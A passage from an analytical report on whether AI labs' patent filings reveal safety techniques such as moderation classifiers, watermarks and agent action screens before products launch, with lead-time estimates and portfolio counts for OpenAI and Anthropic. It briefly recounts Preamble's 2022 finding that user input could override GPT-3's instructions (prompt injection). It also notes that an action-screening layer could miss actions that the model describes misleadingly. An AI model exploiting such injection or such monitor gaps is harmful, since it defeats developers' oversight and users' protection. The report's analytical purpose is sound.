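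An evaluation method is a much less likely candidate. The lab might have a test for whether a new model will deceive its users, but no customer buys the test, and the lab would probably never find out if a rival ran it in-house. A training practice that makes a model less willing to help with weapons is also invisible to customers, although the model is for sale.

This bias can be an advantage in an indicator of commercial use. Suppose a lab invents ten filters and ten evaluation methods. It uses eight of the filters in products and applies for patents on five filters, including four of those eight. An analyst who guesses that every technique in the patent filings is in use will be right about four of the five, or 80 percent. The same guess about all 20 inventions would be right only 40 percent of the time. But an analyst who used the filings to measure the lab's safety research would find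 only a quarter of its inventions and wrongly conclude that it did no work on evaluation.

Preference training also counts as being in commercial use, but customers can't see it, so a lab has less reason to patent it. This bias makes patent filings a better indicator for filters, watermarks and other product features, and a worse one for training methods.

Companies also don't always use inventions they could sell. Harford and colleagues give the example of Kodak, whose engineers patented the first digital camera in the 1970s. Managers chose not to sell it because they feared it would reduce film sales. A lab could likewise patent a safety filter and then shelve it because it blocked too many harmless requests from paying customers.

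### Signs that a patent is in use

Apart from marking, the best-supported sign that a patent is in commercial use is that its owner keeps renewing it. Patent offices charge renewal fees, and an owner who stops paying loses the patent. Svensson (2022), in *Patent Value Indicators and Technological Innovation*, compared several signs with survey answers about patents held by Swedish inventors and smaller firms. Patents were more likely to have reached the market if their owners had renewed them for longer or filed in more countries. Of the signs compared, only renewal was also associated with a profitable product.

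Svensson (2012), in *Commercialization, Renewal, and Quality of Patents*, found that putting a patent to use leads the owner to keep it longer, even after allowing for the patent's quality. Quality has to be allowed for because better inventions could be more likely both to reach the market and to be worth renewing. The first US renewal comes about four years after grant, and a grant usually takes at least two years, so an analyst would have to wait six years or more after the filing to see whether the owner renews.

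Foreign filings appear much sooner. A company normally has a year from its first application to file abroad, and most of those filings become public after the usual publication delay. If the company files an international application, though, it can wait until about 30 months after the priority date to choose countries.

Citations from later patents are a common measure of a patent's value. *Citations, Family Size, Opposition and the Value of Patent Rights* (2003) combines patent records with a survey of patent holders and finds that patents with more citations are worth more. Citations are less closely tied to commercial use, and Svensson found only a weak correlation between the two. Harford and colleagues found that patents they had matched to a product received about 9 percent more citations from the same company's later patents than similar unmatched patents did. Citations also take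 years to build up.

Economists can estimate a patent's value from how the owner's share price moves when the patent office grants it. Harford and colleagues used such estimates to show that companies did better after putting their high-value patents into products. This doesn't show that a high-value patent is more likely to be in use. The method also works only for granted patents owned by listed companies, and a patent on a single safety filter would hardly move the share price of a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet.

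The most promising early sign of commercial use is probably a patent claim that matches something the product visibly does. An analyst can check for a match as soon as the application is public. For example, suppose a claim covers a classifier that reads a chatbot's answer as it appears and cuts it off partway. If the lab's chatbot does stop in the middle of dangerous answers, the lab may well be using the patented method, though it could be getting the same result in some other way.

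It is unclear how reliable such a match is. Harford and colleagues came closest to testing this with their text matching, but they left out the patents' claims because lawyers write them in highly stylised language. They also acknowledge that confirming use would require technical experts.

Combining several signs of commercial use may work better than using one. Abi Younes (2023) trained classifiers on de Rassenfosse's database in *Economic Effect of Patents and the Patent System* and predicted whether a patent reached the market with up to 87 percent accuracy. Much of the predictive power came from information available when the patent was granted. But the patents that companies list on marking pages are more important than average, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise important patents.

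### From a patent to a probability

An analyst can combine a survey rate with one of these signs by working in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the sign if the technique is in use, divided by its probability if the technique is not in use.

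Walsh and colleagues' rate of 55 percent gives starting odds of $0.55/0.45 = 1.22$. If the lab's patent claims match a visible feature of its chatbot, the analyst might judge that match three times as likely when the technique is in use as when it isn't. The odds would then triple to 3.67, a probability of $3.67/4.67$, or 79 percent.

The ratio of three is only a judgement, but a ratio for motive can be estimated from the survey. Firms used 60.2 percent of the patents with a strong commercial motive, which is odds of 1.51. Dividing by the starting odds of 1.22 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Learning that a lab meant to sell a technique should therefore raise the probability of use only from 55 to 60 percent.

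The starting rate can matter as much as the sign:

| Starting rate | After a sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 | After a sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (Walsh and colleagues) | 79% | 92% |
| 31.3% (Harford and colleagues) | 58% | 82% |
| 21.5% (New Economics Papers) | 45% | 73% |

None of these rates is specific to AI software, and there is reason to think 55 percent is too high for it. Walsh and colleagues compare only manufacturing industries. In those where rivals quickly launched competing products, 59 percent of unused patents had failed at least in part, compared with 50 percent in slower industries. These failures included cases where the technology or the market had moved on. AI changes faster than most manufacturing, and a lab could replace a patented classifier before the patent application became public.

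The sample also covers only inventions that the owner thought worth protecting in Europe, Japan and the United States, whereas few recent patent families on generative AI cover even two jurisdictions. The rate of commercial use could be even lower for a company that files in bulk, as SoftBank did in 2023. But a lab can add a classifier to its chatbot without building a new factory, so a larger share of its working inventions may reach customers.

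The surveys also gave owners years to start using their inventions, but the analyst wants to know whether the technique is in use now. In de Rassenfosse's database, companies filed their patents on average more than seven years before the product came out, and web and software companies were not much faster. If only half of the patents that companies eventually use were already in use when the applications became public, the starting rate would fall from 55 to 27.5 percent. The same match between patent claim and chatbot would then raise it to 53 percent instead of 79.

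## Whether patents become visible before or after a product launch

Patent filings are normally published after about 18 months, so a patent search can reveal a safety technique before launch only if the company filed at least that far ahead or the document was published unusually early. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly filed much later than that, sometimes only days before a launch, so their patent documents appeared a year or two after the products.

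### Measuring the lead

Visible lead time is the date of first commercial use minus the date the patent filing became public. It is positive if the filing was public first and negative if the product came first. If $L$ is the launch date, $F$ the priority date and $V$ the date the filing became public, then

$$L - V = (L - F) - (V - F).$$

Here $L - F$ is how long before launch the company filed, and $V - F$ is the publication delay.

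Anthropic filed its patent on computer use, a feature that lets its Claude model operate a computer, before the feature launched, but the patent became public only afterwards. According to PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), a patent analysis firm's report that also covers Anthropic, the priority date was 20 March 2024, the feature launched in October 2024, and the patent office granted the patent on 12 August 2025 without having published the application first. Anthropic filed seven months before launch, but the document took almost 17 months to appear, so the visible lead time was about minus 10 months. The priority date alone would therefore overstate how early outsiders could have learned of the feature from the patent.

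The table shows the visible lead time, in months, for several filing dates and three possible delays. The 11-month delay represents a fast grant, and the 36-month delay represents an application that stays secret until a slower grant.

| When the company filed | Public after 11 months | Public after 18 months | Public after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months before launch | +13 | +6 | −12 |
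| 18 months before launch | +7 | 0 | −18 |
| 12 months before launch | +1 | −6 | −24 |
| On launch day | −11 | −18 | −36 |
| 12 months after launch | −23 | −30 | −48 |

The last row is possible because the American grace period gives inventors a year to file after disclosing an invention. A lab can launch a request-blocking classifier, publish a paper on it the same day, and wait almost a year before filing. The application would then normally become public about two and a half years after customers started using the classifier.

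### Exceptions to the 18-month rule

Under *35 USC 122*, the U.S. patent office must publish an application "promptly" once 18 months have passed since the earliest filing date the applicant claims. The applicant can ask for earlier publication, but a company that wants its technique known has easier ways to announce it, so this option is probably of little use to the analyst.

An early grant matters more, because the patent office publishes every patent it grants and a company can pay for faster examination. A grant within 18 months of the priority date makes the document public sooner than the usual publication schedule would. Jonathan Gillham's *OpenAI Patent List* dates a dozen early OpenAI documents, including eight patents that the office granted without first publishing the applications. Those eight came out between about 8 and 14 months after OpenAI applied for them. Gillham puts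 OpenAI's average time from application to grant at 11 months, compared with 24 for the industry.

That average almost certainly makes OpenAI look faster than it was. All the applications on the list are from 2023, and the latest document on it came out on 30 July 2024. A patent that OpenAI applied for in September 2023 could be on the list only if the office granted it within ten months, and slower applications were not yet public. The dates show that a document can appear well before 18 months, but not how often this happens.

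A company can also keep an application secret beyond the usual 18 months by asking the USPTO not to publish it. According to the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, the company must make this request when it files, and certify that it has not applied and will not apply for a patent on the same invention anywhere that publishes applications after 18 months. The application then becomes public only if the office grants the patent. If the company abandons the application, outsiders may never learn that it existed.

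A company that files mainly at home may lose little by giving up foreign protection. *OpenAI Patents*, a page by the patent research firm GreyB, lists 115 of OpenAI's 140 patents and applications in the United States. It isn't clear how often OpenAI requests nonpublication. The code B1 marks a patent granted with no earlier published application, which could result from either a fast grant or a nonpublication request. A request is the more likely explanation if the patent appears well over 18 months after its priority date.

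The government can also impose a secrecy order on an application if publishing it might harm national security. BlueIron IP's *What types of patent applications are exempt from 18-month publication?* lists applications under these orders as exempt, along with those that are no longer pending. So if a company files an application for a classifier and withdraws it within a year, a patent search won't find it. Secrecy orders are probably a minor problem for chatbot filters, but a patent search can't show how many applications they cover because those applications aren't published.

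All these exceptions affect an individual company's patent record. An analyst who assumes every filing is published after 18 months may check too late for a company that gets patents quickly, and may stop checking too soon for one that keeps its applications secret.

### Research on longer time scales

Economists have studied when patents appear, but mostly relative to research spending or to the spread of a technology over decades, rather than to product launches.

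Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1986) asked in *Patents and R&D* whether firms' patenting depends on their research spending several years earlier. They found a significant effect of R&D on patenting, most of it within the first year, and no strong evidence of a long lag. This mildly supports using patent filings as an early indicator. If companies file soon after doing the research and then take years to turn it into a product, the application has plenty of time to become public before launch.

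Their evidence on the lag is weak, though, and they warned that their sample was large but not very informative about it. They found that R&D spending was close to a random walk, meaning that each year's spending was roughly the previous year's plus an unpredictable change. When a firm spends similar amounts year after year, it's hard to tell which year's money paid for a given patent. They also reported wide and "semi-permanent" differences in patenting policy between firms, so even a well-measured average might not describe one lab well.

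*The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) looks at a far longer timescale. It uses the text of patents, job advertisements and earnings calls (companies' regular discussions of their results with investors) to identify phrases associated with new technologies, then follows the job advertisements that mention them. Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor of the United States produced 56 percent of the most economically important technologies. Hiring then took around 50 years to spread fully to the rest of the country.

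The normal 18-month publication delay is only 3 percent of 50 years, so it hardly matters to someone studying how a technology changes the labour market. AI products change much faster. OpenAI launched a classifier for harmful text in August 2022 and released its successor about 25 months later, in September 2024, so the delay would take up about 70 percent of the time between them. Kalyani and colleagues measured the spread of jobs across the country, so their 50-year figure doesn't measure how long a company waits between filing for a patent on an invention and first selling it.

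De Rassenfosse's database of products and their patents comes closer to measuring this. It shows an average gap of more than seven years between filing and product, which makes patents look much better as an early signal. Subtracting the 18 months before publication leaves a lead of more than five years. But a new version of an established product can depend on a patent from the first version. If the database links the old patent to the new version, the gap will be much longer than the time from filing to the technique's first use. The figure also comes only from companies with marking pages.

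It is still a reason not to assume that every company files at the last minute. For example, a lab that spent years developing a watermark might well have filed early enough for the application to be public at launch.

### Filing just before launch

OpenAI seems to file as a launch approaches. According to PatentVest, it filed its main patent application on Canvas, ChatGPT's side-by-side editor, three days before the product appeared. Four of its patents on generating video have a priority date of 14 February 2024, the day before it announced Sora, its video model. At the normal delay, the Sora applications would have become public in mid-August 2025, 18 months after the announcement. (An announcement isn't always the same as first commercial use, so the lag behind actual use could be shorter.)

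GreyB argues that patent activity tends to come before major product announcements, so competitors who monitor it can anticipate market changes. The filings for Canvas and Sora did come first, but by a few days at most. Competitors couldn't read them for another year and a half, by which time they could have tried Canvas themselves.

At least one OpenAI patent has a better claim to be early. In April 2023 the company applied for a patent on training a model to operate a computer by learning from video, and the patent office granted it on 30 January 2024. Anthropic launched its computer-use feature nine months later. PatentVest says OpenAI filed roughly two years before computer use became a competitive product category. An analyst who found the patent in January 2024 might have guessed that the industry would move toward computer use.

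The patent was visible this early only because it was granted quickly. With the normal delay, the application would have become public in October 2024, the same month as Anthropic's launch. The patent also covers a way to train a model from labelled and unlabelled video, which is weak evidence that OpenAI or anyone else would soon sell a computer-using assistant. It's much easier to recognise the patent as an early sign now that the products exist.

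The lead time between a patent application's publication and a product's launch can't be calculated until the product launches. For example, PatentVest found no OpenAI product matching a patent application on AI assistants that negotiate with other people's assistants. If OpenAI launches one in 2028, the application will have been public for years, but if it never does, there will be no lead time to measure. Averaging only over launched products leaves out these cases, so it can make patents seem to appear later relative to launches than they do. Averaging over every patent that resembles a later product can make them seem to appear earlier than they do, because resemblances are easy to find in hindsight.

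### Safety techniques with known histories

A fair test starts with the techniques instead of the patents. The table covers the following:

- OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags harmful text
- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training
- deliberative alignment, which trains OpenAI's reasoning models on written safety rules and teaches them to reason about those rules before answering
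- Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written set of principles
- SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated content
- defences against prompt injection from Preamble, an AI security start-up, and Microsoft

"No patent found" refers to the developer's own public filings. "Not checked" leaves open whether a patent exists.

| Technique | First paper | First commercial use | Earliest priority date | First patent publication |
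|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier (OpenAI) | August 2022 | August 2022 | Probably the first half of 2023 | Between late July and December 2024 |
| RLHF (OpenAI) | Not checked | January 2022 or earlier | No patent found | No patent found |
| Deliberative alignment (OpenAI) | December 2024 | December 2024 or earlier | Exact date not found | Exact date not found |
| Constitutional AI (Anthropic) | Not checked | Not checked | No patent found | No patent found |
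| SynthID (Google) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Prompt-injection defence (Preamble) | Not checked | October 2024 or earlier | May 2022 | Around November 2023, if on schedule |
| Defence against attacks on generative models (Microsoft) | Not checked | Not checked | November 2023 or earlier | May 2025 or earlier, if on schedule |

No row shows a patent document that was definitely public before the technique went into use.

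#### OpenAI's moderation classifier

The moderation classifier is the closest real case to the request-blocking classifier that the analyst wants to track. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it. OpenAI released the paper in August 2022, together with a free service that ran the classifier for its business customers. One of them, Inworld, was already using it to keep its AI-based virtual characters appropriate for their audiences. OpenAI called the service "faster and more accurate", which suggests that an older version existed, so the general idea may have been in use earlier.

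PatentVest convincingly connects the service with US application 2024/0362421. The application covers a classifier for sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content, and a training process that repeatedly cleans its data. It also covers measures to keep the classifier from giving too much weight to a single loaded word. The paper likewise covers data quality control and ways to prevent overfitting, which is when a model learns quirks of its training examples instead of the general pattern.

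The application number gives a good idea of when it became public. US publication numbers start with the year and then rise as the year goes on. Gillham's list has application 2024/0249186 coming out on 25 July 2024, so number 2024/0362421 must have come out between then and the end of December. If the numbers rose at a steady pace, the date was in late October:

$$\frac{362{,}421}{249{,}186} \times 207 \approx 301,$$

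where 207 is 25 July's place in the year, and day 301 is 27 October.

The classifier had therefore been in commercial use for 23 to 29 months when its patent application was published. Subtracting 18 months from the publication date puts the priority date between late January and the end of June 2023, most likely in April. OpenAI seems to have filed about eight months after launch, relying on the American grace period. The estimated visible lead time is $-8 - 18 = -26$ months.

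OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a successor to the classifier on 26 September 2024. The successor was built on a newer model, GPT-4o, and could check images as well as text. If the October estimate is right, the patent application on the original classifier was published about a month later. An analyst who treated the application as news of a recent launch would have been wrong about both when the technique went into use and which version customers were getting.

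#### Training methods

Patent filings are even less useful as an early indicator for training methods. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), a retrospective by the company's chief executive, dates the release of OpenAI's InstructGPT models to January 2022 and quotes OpenAI as saying it used RLHF to make them follow instructions safely. PatentVest reports that OpenAI published RLHF without patenting it. Nearly five years after the release, an analyst relying on OpenAI's patent filings would still have no sign of its most important safety technique.

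Constitutional AI has no matching patent among Anthropic's known filings either. PatentVest attributes only one patent family to Anthropic's own researchers, the one on computer use. Lead time is undefined for a technique with no patent, and waiting longer helps only if the company has filed an application.

The order of patent and launch is harder to establish for deliberative alignment. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* described the method on 20 December 2024 and reported that the company had already used it to train its o-series models. IPqwery's *Openai Opco, LLC*, an automatically compiled list of the company's patents and trademarks, includes "Deliberative alignment of language models to comply with policies" under 2025. But PatentVest wrote in July 2026 that OpenAI had no patent on an alignment method.

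The publication delay may explain the disagreement. If OpenAI filed on the day it described the method, the application would have become public around 20 June 2026, perhaps too late for PatentVest's data. If it filed a few months later, the application would still have been unpublished in July. PatentVest may also have missed the application or put it in a different category. Either way, OpenAI's announcement was the earlier and clearer evidence of use.

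#### Watermarks and prompt injection

Google's SynthID watermark would be a particularly good test of the indicator, because Google files far more AI patent applications than OpenAI or Anthropic, and companies have reason to patent product features like watermarks. For an application to have been public before the watermark was first used in a product, Google would normally have had to file it at least 18 months before that use. If Google's dates resembled OpenAI's, it would be hard to attribute the indicator's poor results to labs filing too few applications.

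Preamble's patent application is the best candidate for one that became public before a product launch. According to the company's 2026 retrospective, it found in early May 2022 that a user's input could override the company's instructions to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It reported this to OpenAI on 3 May and applied for a patent on a defence that separates trusted instructions from untrusted text, but chose not to publicise the exact attack. Preamble (2024) confirms that it filed a provisional application that month. If the full application was published on schedule, it became public around November 2023.

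Other researchers had described the same attack by then. The programmer Simon Willison had named it "prompt injection", and, by Preamble's account, the security organisation OWASP ranked it as the top vulnerability in language model applications in autumn 2023. Preamble had originally called it "command injection" in its application, so a search for the popular name might have missed the filing. Even a company that claims to have discovered the problem and filed at once appeared in the patent record only after the problem was well known.

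Knowing that Preamble had a defence could still have been useful if the defence wasn't already on sale. Preamble's announcement of the patent describes a platform with defences against prompt injection, so the company was offering some kind of defence by October 2024. That would make the visible lead time at most about 11 months. It could just as easily be negative, because Preamble doesn't give a launch date, and its announcement doesn't make clear whether the platform separates text as the patent describes.

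Anyone who waited for granted patents would have learned less, and later. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* dates Preamble's grant to 15 October 2024, about 29 months after the provisional application. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2025* lists a patent on a prompt-injection classifier in March 2025 and one on prompt-injection detection in June. Microsoft filed an application on preventing attacks on generative models on 21 November 2023. Prosecution Insights' *Preventing Attacks on Generative Models* shows that the examiner had issued a final rejection by April 2026, about 29 months later. Microsoft may have been using the method throughout that period.

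These cases are too few to give a typical lead time, and many of them come from OpenAI. But the patent filing for the moderation classifier, the safety technique with the clearest dates, became public more than two years after launch. An analyst would need examples of filings that became public before launch to treat safety patents as an early signal, and the known cases include no clear example.

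### Estimating the filings that are still hidden

The publication delay also makes recent patent counts too low. GreyB lists 56 applications that OpenAI filed in 2025 but only 2 from 2026, and attributes the drop to this delay.

If the share of filings that are normally public at a given age is known, the count can be corrected. Let $n$ be the number of filings visible so far and $s$ the share normally public at that age. The estimated total is

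$$N = \frac{n}{s}.$$

Suppose the analyst finds 60 applications on content classifiers filed in one month, and 30 percent of applications are usually public by that age. The estimated total is $60/0.3 = 200$, so about 140 are not yet public. Insurers estimate the number of accidents not yet reported in a similar way.

Thirty percent of filings could be public before 18 months because a filing's age depends on which filing date the analyst uses. A full application that follows a year-old provisional is published only about six months after it was filed, while one with no earlier filing takes 18 months. If 30 percent of applications follow a year-old provisional, about 30 percent will be public eight months after the full filing, even without any early grants.

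PatentVest overlooks this distinction when it says everything OpenAI has filed since roughly early 2025 is invisible. GreyB could already count 56 applications from 2025, presumably because many claimed an earlier priority date or led to a quick grant. The applications still hidden are mostly for newer inventions, which are the ones an early indicator depends on.

To estimate $s$, the analyst can take an older group of filings, such as those from at least three years ago, and check what share of them was public at each age. The group has to be old enough for nearly all its applications to have been published. Otherwise, as Gillham's list shows, it contains only applications that were published quickly, and the estimated share is much too high.

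The estimate becomes unreliable quickly as the share falls. In every row below, the estimated total is 200 filings:

| Visible filings | Assumed share public | Total if the true share is one point higher | Total if it is one point lower | Standard error from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 194 | 207 | 22 |
| 20 | 10% | 182 | 222 | 42 |
| 10 | 5% | 167 | 250 | 62 |
| 4 | 2% | 133 | 400 | 99 |

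The last column is $\sqrt{n(1-s)}/s$, which assumes that each filing has the same independent chance of being public. With 60 visible filings, the true total would usually be between about 160 and 240. With four visible filings, one more or one fewer changes the estimate by 50, and an error of one percentage point in the visible share can double the estimate.

Real filings are not independent, which makes the errors larger. SoftBank's mass filing of 2023 reached WIPO's count only in 2025, so someone correcting the 2023 figures in early 2024 would have had almost no SoftBank filings to scale up. The correction assumes that the hidden filings are like the visible ones, so it misses a company that suddenly starts filing in bulk.

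The share can also change over time. Suppose companies again filed 200 applications in the month, but 50 percent of them, rather than 30 percent, followed a year-old provisional. The analyst would see 100 after eight months, divide by the old share and get 333. Filings would seem to have risen by two-thirds even though the number had stayed the same. A shift in the other direction would look like a sharp drop. For instance, if OpenAI stopped getting fast grants, an analyst who expected its patents after 11 months would see hardly any new documents for about seven months.

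The correction doesn't help when the visible count is zero, because zero divided by any share is still zero. For example, PARAT, CSET's tracker of companies' AI activity, counts no AI patents filed by Anthropic between 2014 and 2024. Anthropic's patent on computer use has a priority date in March 2024, but the document was secret until August 2025.

An analyst studying an industry with thousands of filings can reasonably correct the counts for unpublished applications, provided the filings are old enough that perhaps a third are public, and leave out anything more recent. The correction adds very little when the analyst is studying a single technique at a single lab. It might suggest that 140 applications on content classifiers are still unpublished, but the analyst can't tell whether one of them describes the classifier in the lab's chatbot without reading them.

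## What the frontier labs have filed

Google and Microsoft each apply for hundreds of US AI patents a year, OpenAI for a few dozen, Anthropic for a handful, and xAI and DeepSeek apparently for none. OpenAI's filings include at least four safety techniques. Anthropic owns several patents that sound like safety research, but they appear to come from IBM.

### Applications in 2025

IFI CLAIMS gives these US totals for AI applications in 2025:

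| Company | US applications |
|---|---|
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| Alibaba | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |
| xAI | 0 |

These are probably applications that became public in 2025, although IFI CLAIMS describes them as filed that year. When it released the figures on 28 July 2026, an application with no earlier priority date would normally have been public only if the company had filed it by late January 2025. A count by filing date would therefore have missed much of the year, and most trends would have appeared to fall in 2025. But IFI CLAIMS reports that US applications on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) rose by 40 percent that year.

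Anthropic's record also fits a count by publication date better than one by filing date. IFI CLAIMS's figure of seven is close to the eight US filings on GreyB's list that first became public in 2025, three as granted patents and five as pending applications. GreyB shows no US filings made that year. Its yearly table puts eight filings in 2024 and only one in 2025, which is probably the international application that Anthropic filed that March. If IFI CLAIMS did count by publication date, OpenAI's 27 applications mostly reflect decisions it made in 2023 and 2024.

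The zero counts depend on which company names IFI CLAIMS searched. xAI belongs to SpaceX and could file under its parent's name. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, so an analyst should also search for High-Flyer and for the Chinese names of both companies. IFI CLAIMS found no DeepSeek patents anywhere in the world, which makes it less likely that DeepSeek files only in China.

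US counts can be very misleading for other Chinese companies. The table lists only four US applications for Alibaba, while WIPO counts 353 generative AI patent families worldwide for Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group.

### Why OpenAI's total ranges from 35 to 140

Published totals for OpenAI differ by a factor of four, mainly because they count different things:

| Who counted | Total | What the total covers | Counted up to |
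|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 35 | Filings worldwide, in a study of generative AI | Late 2025 |
| PatentVest | 69 | "Families", including 20 from companies OpenAI bought | July 2026 |
| GreyB | 140 | Individual applications and patents, in 75 families | 2026 |

WIPO's total is the lowest partly because it is the oldest. It may also leave out some safety techniques, such as classifiers that label text as harmful, which might not count as generative AI because they don't generate anything. WIPO describes OpenAI's patents as covering multimodal interfaces, code generation, image generation and text editing, and doesn't mention safety.

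Of the 69 patent families PatentVest counts for OpenAI, OpenAI filed 49 itself. Sixteen came from Rain Neuromorphics, a chip start-up, and four from Rockset, a database company. These 20 don't reflect OpenAI's own research, and none is about making AI safer.

PatentVest also uses "family" loosely. It counts two US applications and one international application for the same screen overlay as three families, although they share a title. It estimates that the 69 families describe only 34 to 36 distinct inventions, which is too low because OpenAI's 49 families alone have about 40 different titles. The estimate makes sense if it covers only those 49, and would then mean that repeat filings raise OpenAI's count by about 40 percent. Its similarity to WIPO's figure of 35 is probably a coincidence.

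GreyB lists 140 documents in 75 families, a difference of 65, because it counts each document in a family separately. Since 115 of the documents are American, at most 25 of the extra 65 can be foreign versions, and at least 40 are additional US documents in the same families. Further down, the same page gives totals of 110 documents and 58 families, probably left over from an earlier update. Its yearly table also includes five applications from 2018 to 2021, although PatentVest dates OpenAI's own first filing to mid-2022. Those five probably came from Rain and Rockset, whose earliest priority dates are in 2018.

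The most useful figure for tracking safety techniques is the number of inventions OpenAI filed itself, roughly 35, which is few enough for an analyst to read them all.

### OpenAI's safety filings

PatentVest's summaries of those filings include four techniques meant to prevent harm:

| Document | Technique | Status | Product or service PatentVest connects it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2024/0362421 | Classifying harmful text | Application | Moderation service |
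| US 12,387,007 | Removing personal information | Granted | Content and privacy tools |
| US 12,406,207 | Checking custom assistants against OpenAI's policies | Granted | The GPT Store |
| US 2025/0348183 | Screening the actions of an agent that uses a computer | Application | Operator |

OpenAI's moderation classifier was in use about two years before the patent application for it became public. According to GreyB, later patents have cited the application 11 times, which puts it among OpenAI's ten most cited documents. OpenAI's most cited patent, on generating images from text, has 40 citations.

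The personal-data scrubber uses two models. A large "teacher" model learns when a name is private, as in a medical record, and when it is public, as in a news story. OpenAI then trains a smaller, cheaper "student" model to make the same judgments, and the student does the redacting. PatentVest doesn't link the patent to a named product. OpenAI could run the scrubber on its training data, where customers would never see it, or sell it as a service, so the patent is weaker evidence of use than the patent application for the classifier.

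OpenAI's patent "Systems and methods for generating customized AI models" describes a system for building custom versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls GPTs. When a user finishes building a GPT, a separate evaluator model automatically checks whether it complies with OpenAI's policies before it goes live. A search of patent titles for safety terms would miss this patent.

The action-screening technique appears in a patent application for an invisible overlay that lets a model control other programs. The overlay takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which replies with an instruction such as where to click. Before the overlay passes the click to the program underneath, a safety layer reads the model's written description of what it is about to do and blocks the action if it looks dangerous. This should catch harmful actions that the model describes accurately, but it could miss those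 with wrong or misleading descriptions.

The same application describes a small validator model that checks whether a click will land on the right button. The check could prevent an accident, such as deleting a file instead of saving it, but it's mainly meant to make the agent work properly. An analyst could reasonably count the safety layer and leave out the validator.

OpenAI's wording makes these filings hard to find. Many of its patents call the model a "generative response engine", a term that PatentVest thinks the company invented. A query that requires "language model" or "generative model" could miss the overlay, whose title uses OpenAI's term. Adding that term to the query would fix this for OpenAI, but other labs may use their own terms.

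PatentVest read mostly the patents' descriptions, so its summaries don't establish what OpenAI claims. This matters little for the classifier and the scrubber, where the safety technique is the whole invention. In the other two patents, the safety technique is one part of a larger system, so an analyst would have to read their claims before recording them as safety patents.

### Whether OpenAI has patented alignment

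PatentVest states that none of OpenAI's patents covers an alignment method, but elsewhere in the same analysis it makes the weaker claim that there is "almost nothing on safety and alignment".

The stronger statement is easiest to defend if alignment means training a model to follow its developer's rules or values. The moderation classifier, the policy check and the action screen all work outside the main model and leave its behaviour unchanged. If OpenAI uses the scrubber on training data, it could change what a model learns, but its purpose is privacy.

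Application US 2025/0274411 may be an exception even on this narrow definition. It covers reactions in a chat, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a laugh, which the model can send to users and learn from. PatentVest groups it with patents on ChatGPT's interface, but training a model on signs that users liked its answers is a form of preference training. This training may not make the model safer, since people may give a thumbs-up to an answer that is pleasant but wrong.

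The 2025 document on deliberative alignment that IPqwery lists would be a much clearer exception, because training a model to comply with policies is alignment under almost any definition.

Under a broader definition of alignment, which includes anything that keeps a system acting as its users and developers intend, the action screen, the policy check and one of OpenAI's plugin patents would all count. Plugins let ChatGPT use outside services, and the patent covers a check that a service's description file is hosted on the service's own website, so that an impostor can't take the service's place.

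The number of alignment patents among PatentVest's 49 filings could therefore be anything from zero to four. For someone tracking safety techniques in products, the four filings in the table are more useful than the "alignment" label. They cover filtering harmful content and stopping an AI agent before it does something dangerous, which are two of the things customers most need from an agent. PatentVest's statement is good evidence only that OpenAI had no published patent on its best-known training methods, such as RLHF.

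### Anthropic's patents from Adept

Anthropic's name on a patent doesn't reliably show who made the invention. *Generation of agentic trajectories for training artificial intelligence agents*, US patent 12,437,238, lists Anthropic as the assignee. The application dates from 7 October 2024, and the patent office granted the patent exactly a year later. It covers a system that records how a person uses a program, turns the clicks and typing into commands, and trains an agent on them to do the same task.

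The patent claims priority from eight provisional applications, with titles such as "Adept Recorder" and "Adept Workflow Language". Adept was a start-up that built AI agents for office work. The patent's description still contains the company's introduction to itself, including the sentence "Adept is an ML research and product lab". Adept co-founder David Luan is one of the inventors, and three other inventors wrote Adept blog posts that the patent cites.

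US patent 12,619,815 is based on the same eight provisionals and also lists Anthropic as the assignee. *Magnitude invariant multimodal agent for efficient image-text interface automation* (Hawthorne, Kirazci and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to feed screenshots and text into one model. Each colour value in an image becomes a string of ones and minus ones, so that later rescaling steps in the model don't distort it. The two patents cover how to train an agent and how it reads a screen, and neither is about safety.

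PatentVest accepts that Anthropic acquired nearly all its patents, but is almost certainly mistaken in calling US patent 12,387,036 the company's single home-grown patent. The title of that patent, "Multimodal agent for efficient image-text interface automation", matches that of the patent by Hawthorne and colleagues except that it lacks the words "magnitude invariant". PatentVest gives the priority date of 12,387,036 as 20 March 2024, the day that five of the eight Adept provisionals were filed.

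Counts from two patent research firms point the same way. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis*, which runs to 23 September 2025, found 18 patent families. GreyB's later list has seven more US documents, all on agents that use software, but still only 18 families. The new documents must therefore have joined a family that was already there, and the supposedly home-grown patent is the only earlier one on the same subject. (The two firms might group patents differently, so this isn't proof on its own.)

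Lumenci's classification probably explains how the mistake arose. It lists 60 of Anthropic's 61 patent documents as acquired and one as "originally assigned", a label that can apply if Anthropic owned the patent when the document first became public. The patent office doesn't publish provisional applications by themselves, so a database that records only the first published owner would omit Adept. PatentVest cites Lumenci's count as independent support, but a category based on ownership can't show where the research took place.

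If Adept made the first filing, the visible lead time for Anthropic's computer-use feature is the gap between Adept's filing and Anthropic's launch, so it doesn't show how long before a launch Anthropic files its own patents.

IFI CLAIMS counted seven Anthropic applications in 2025. If it counted them by publication date, most or all are probably Adept's inventions. Anthropic may have no published patents on research that began at Anthropic.

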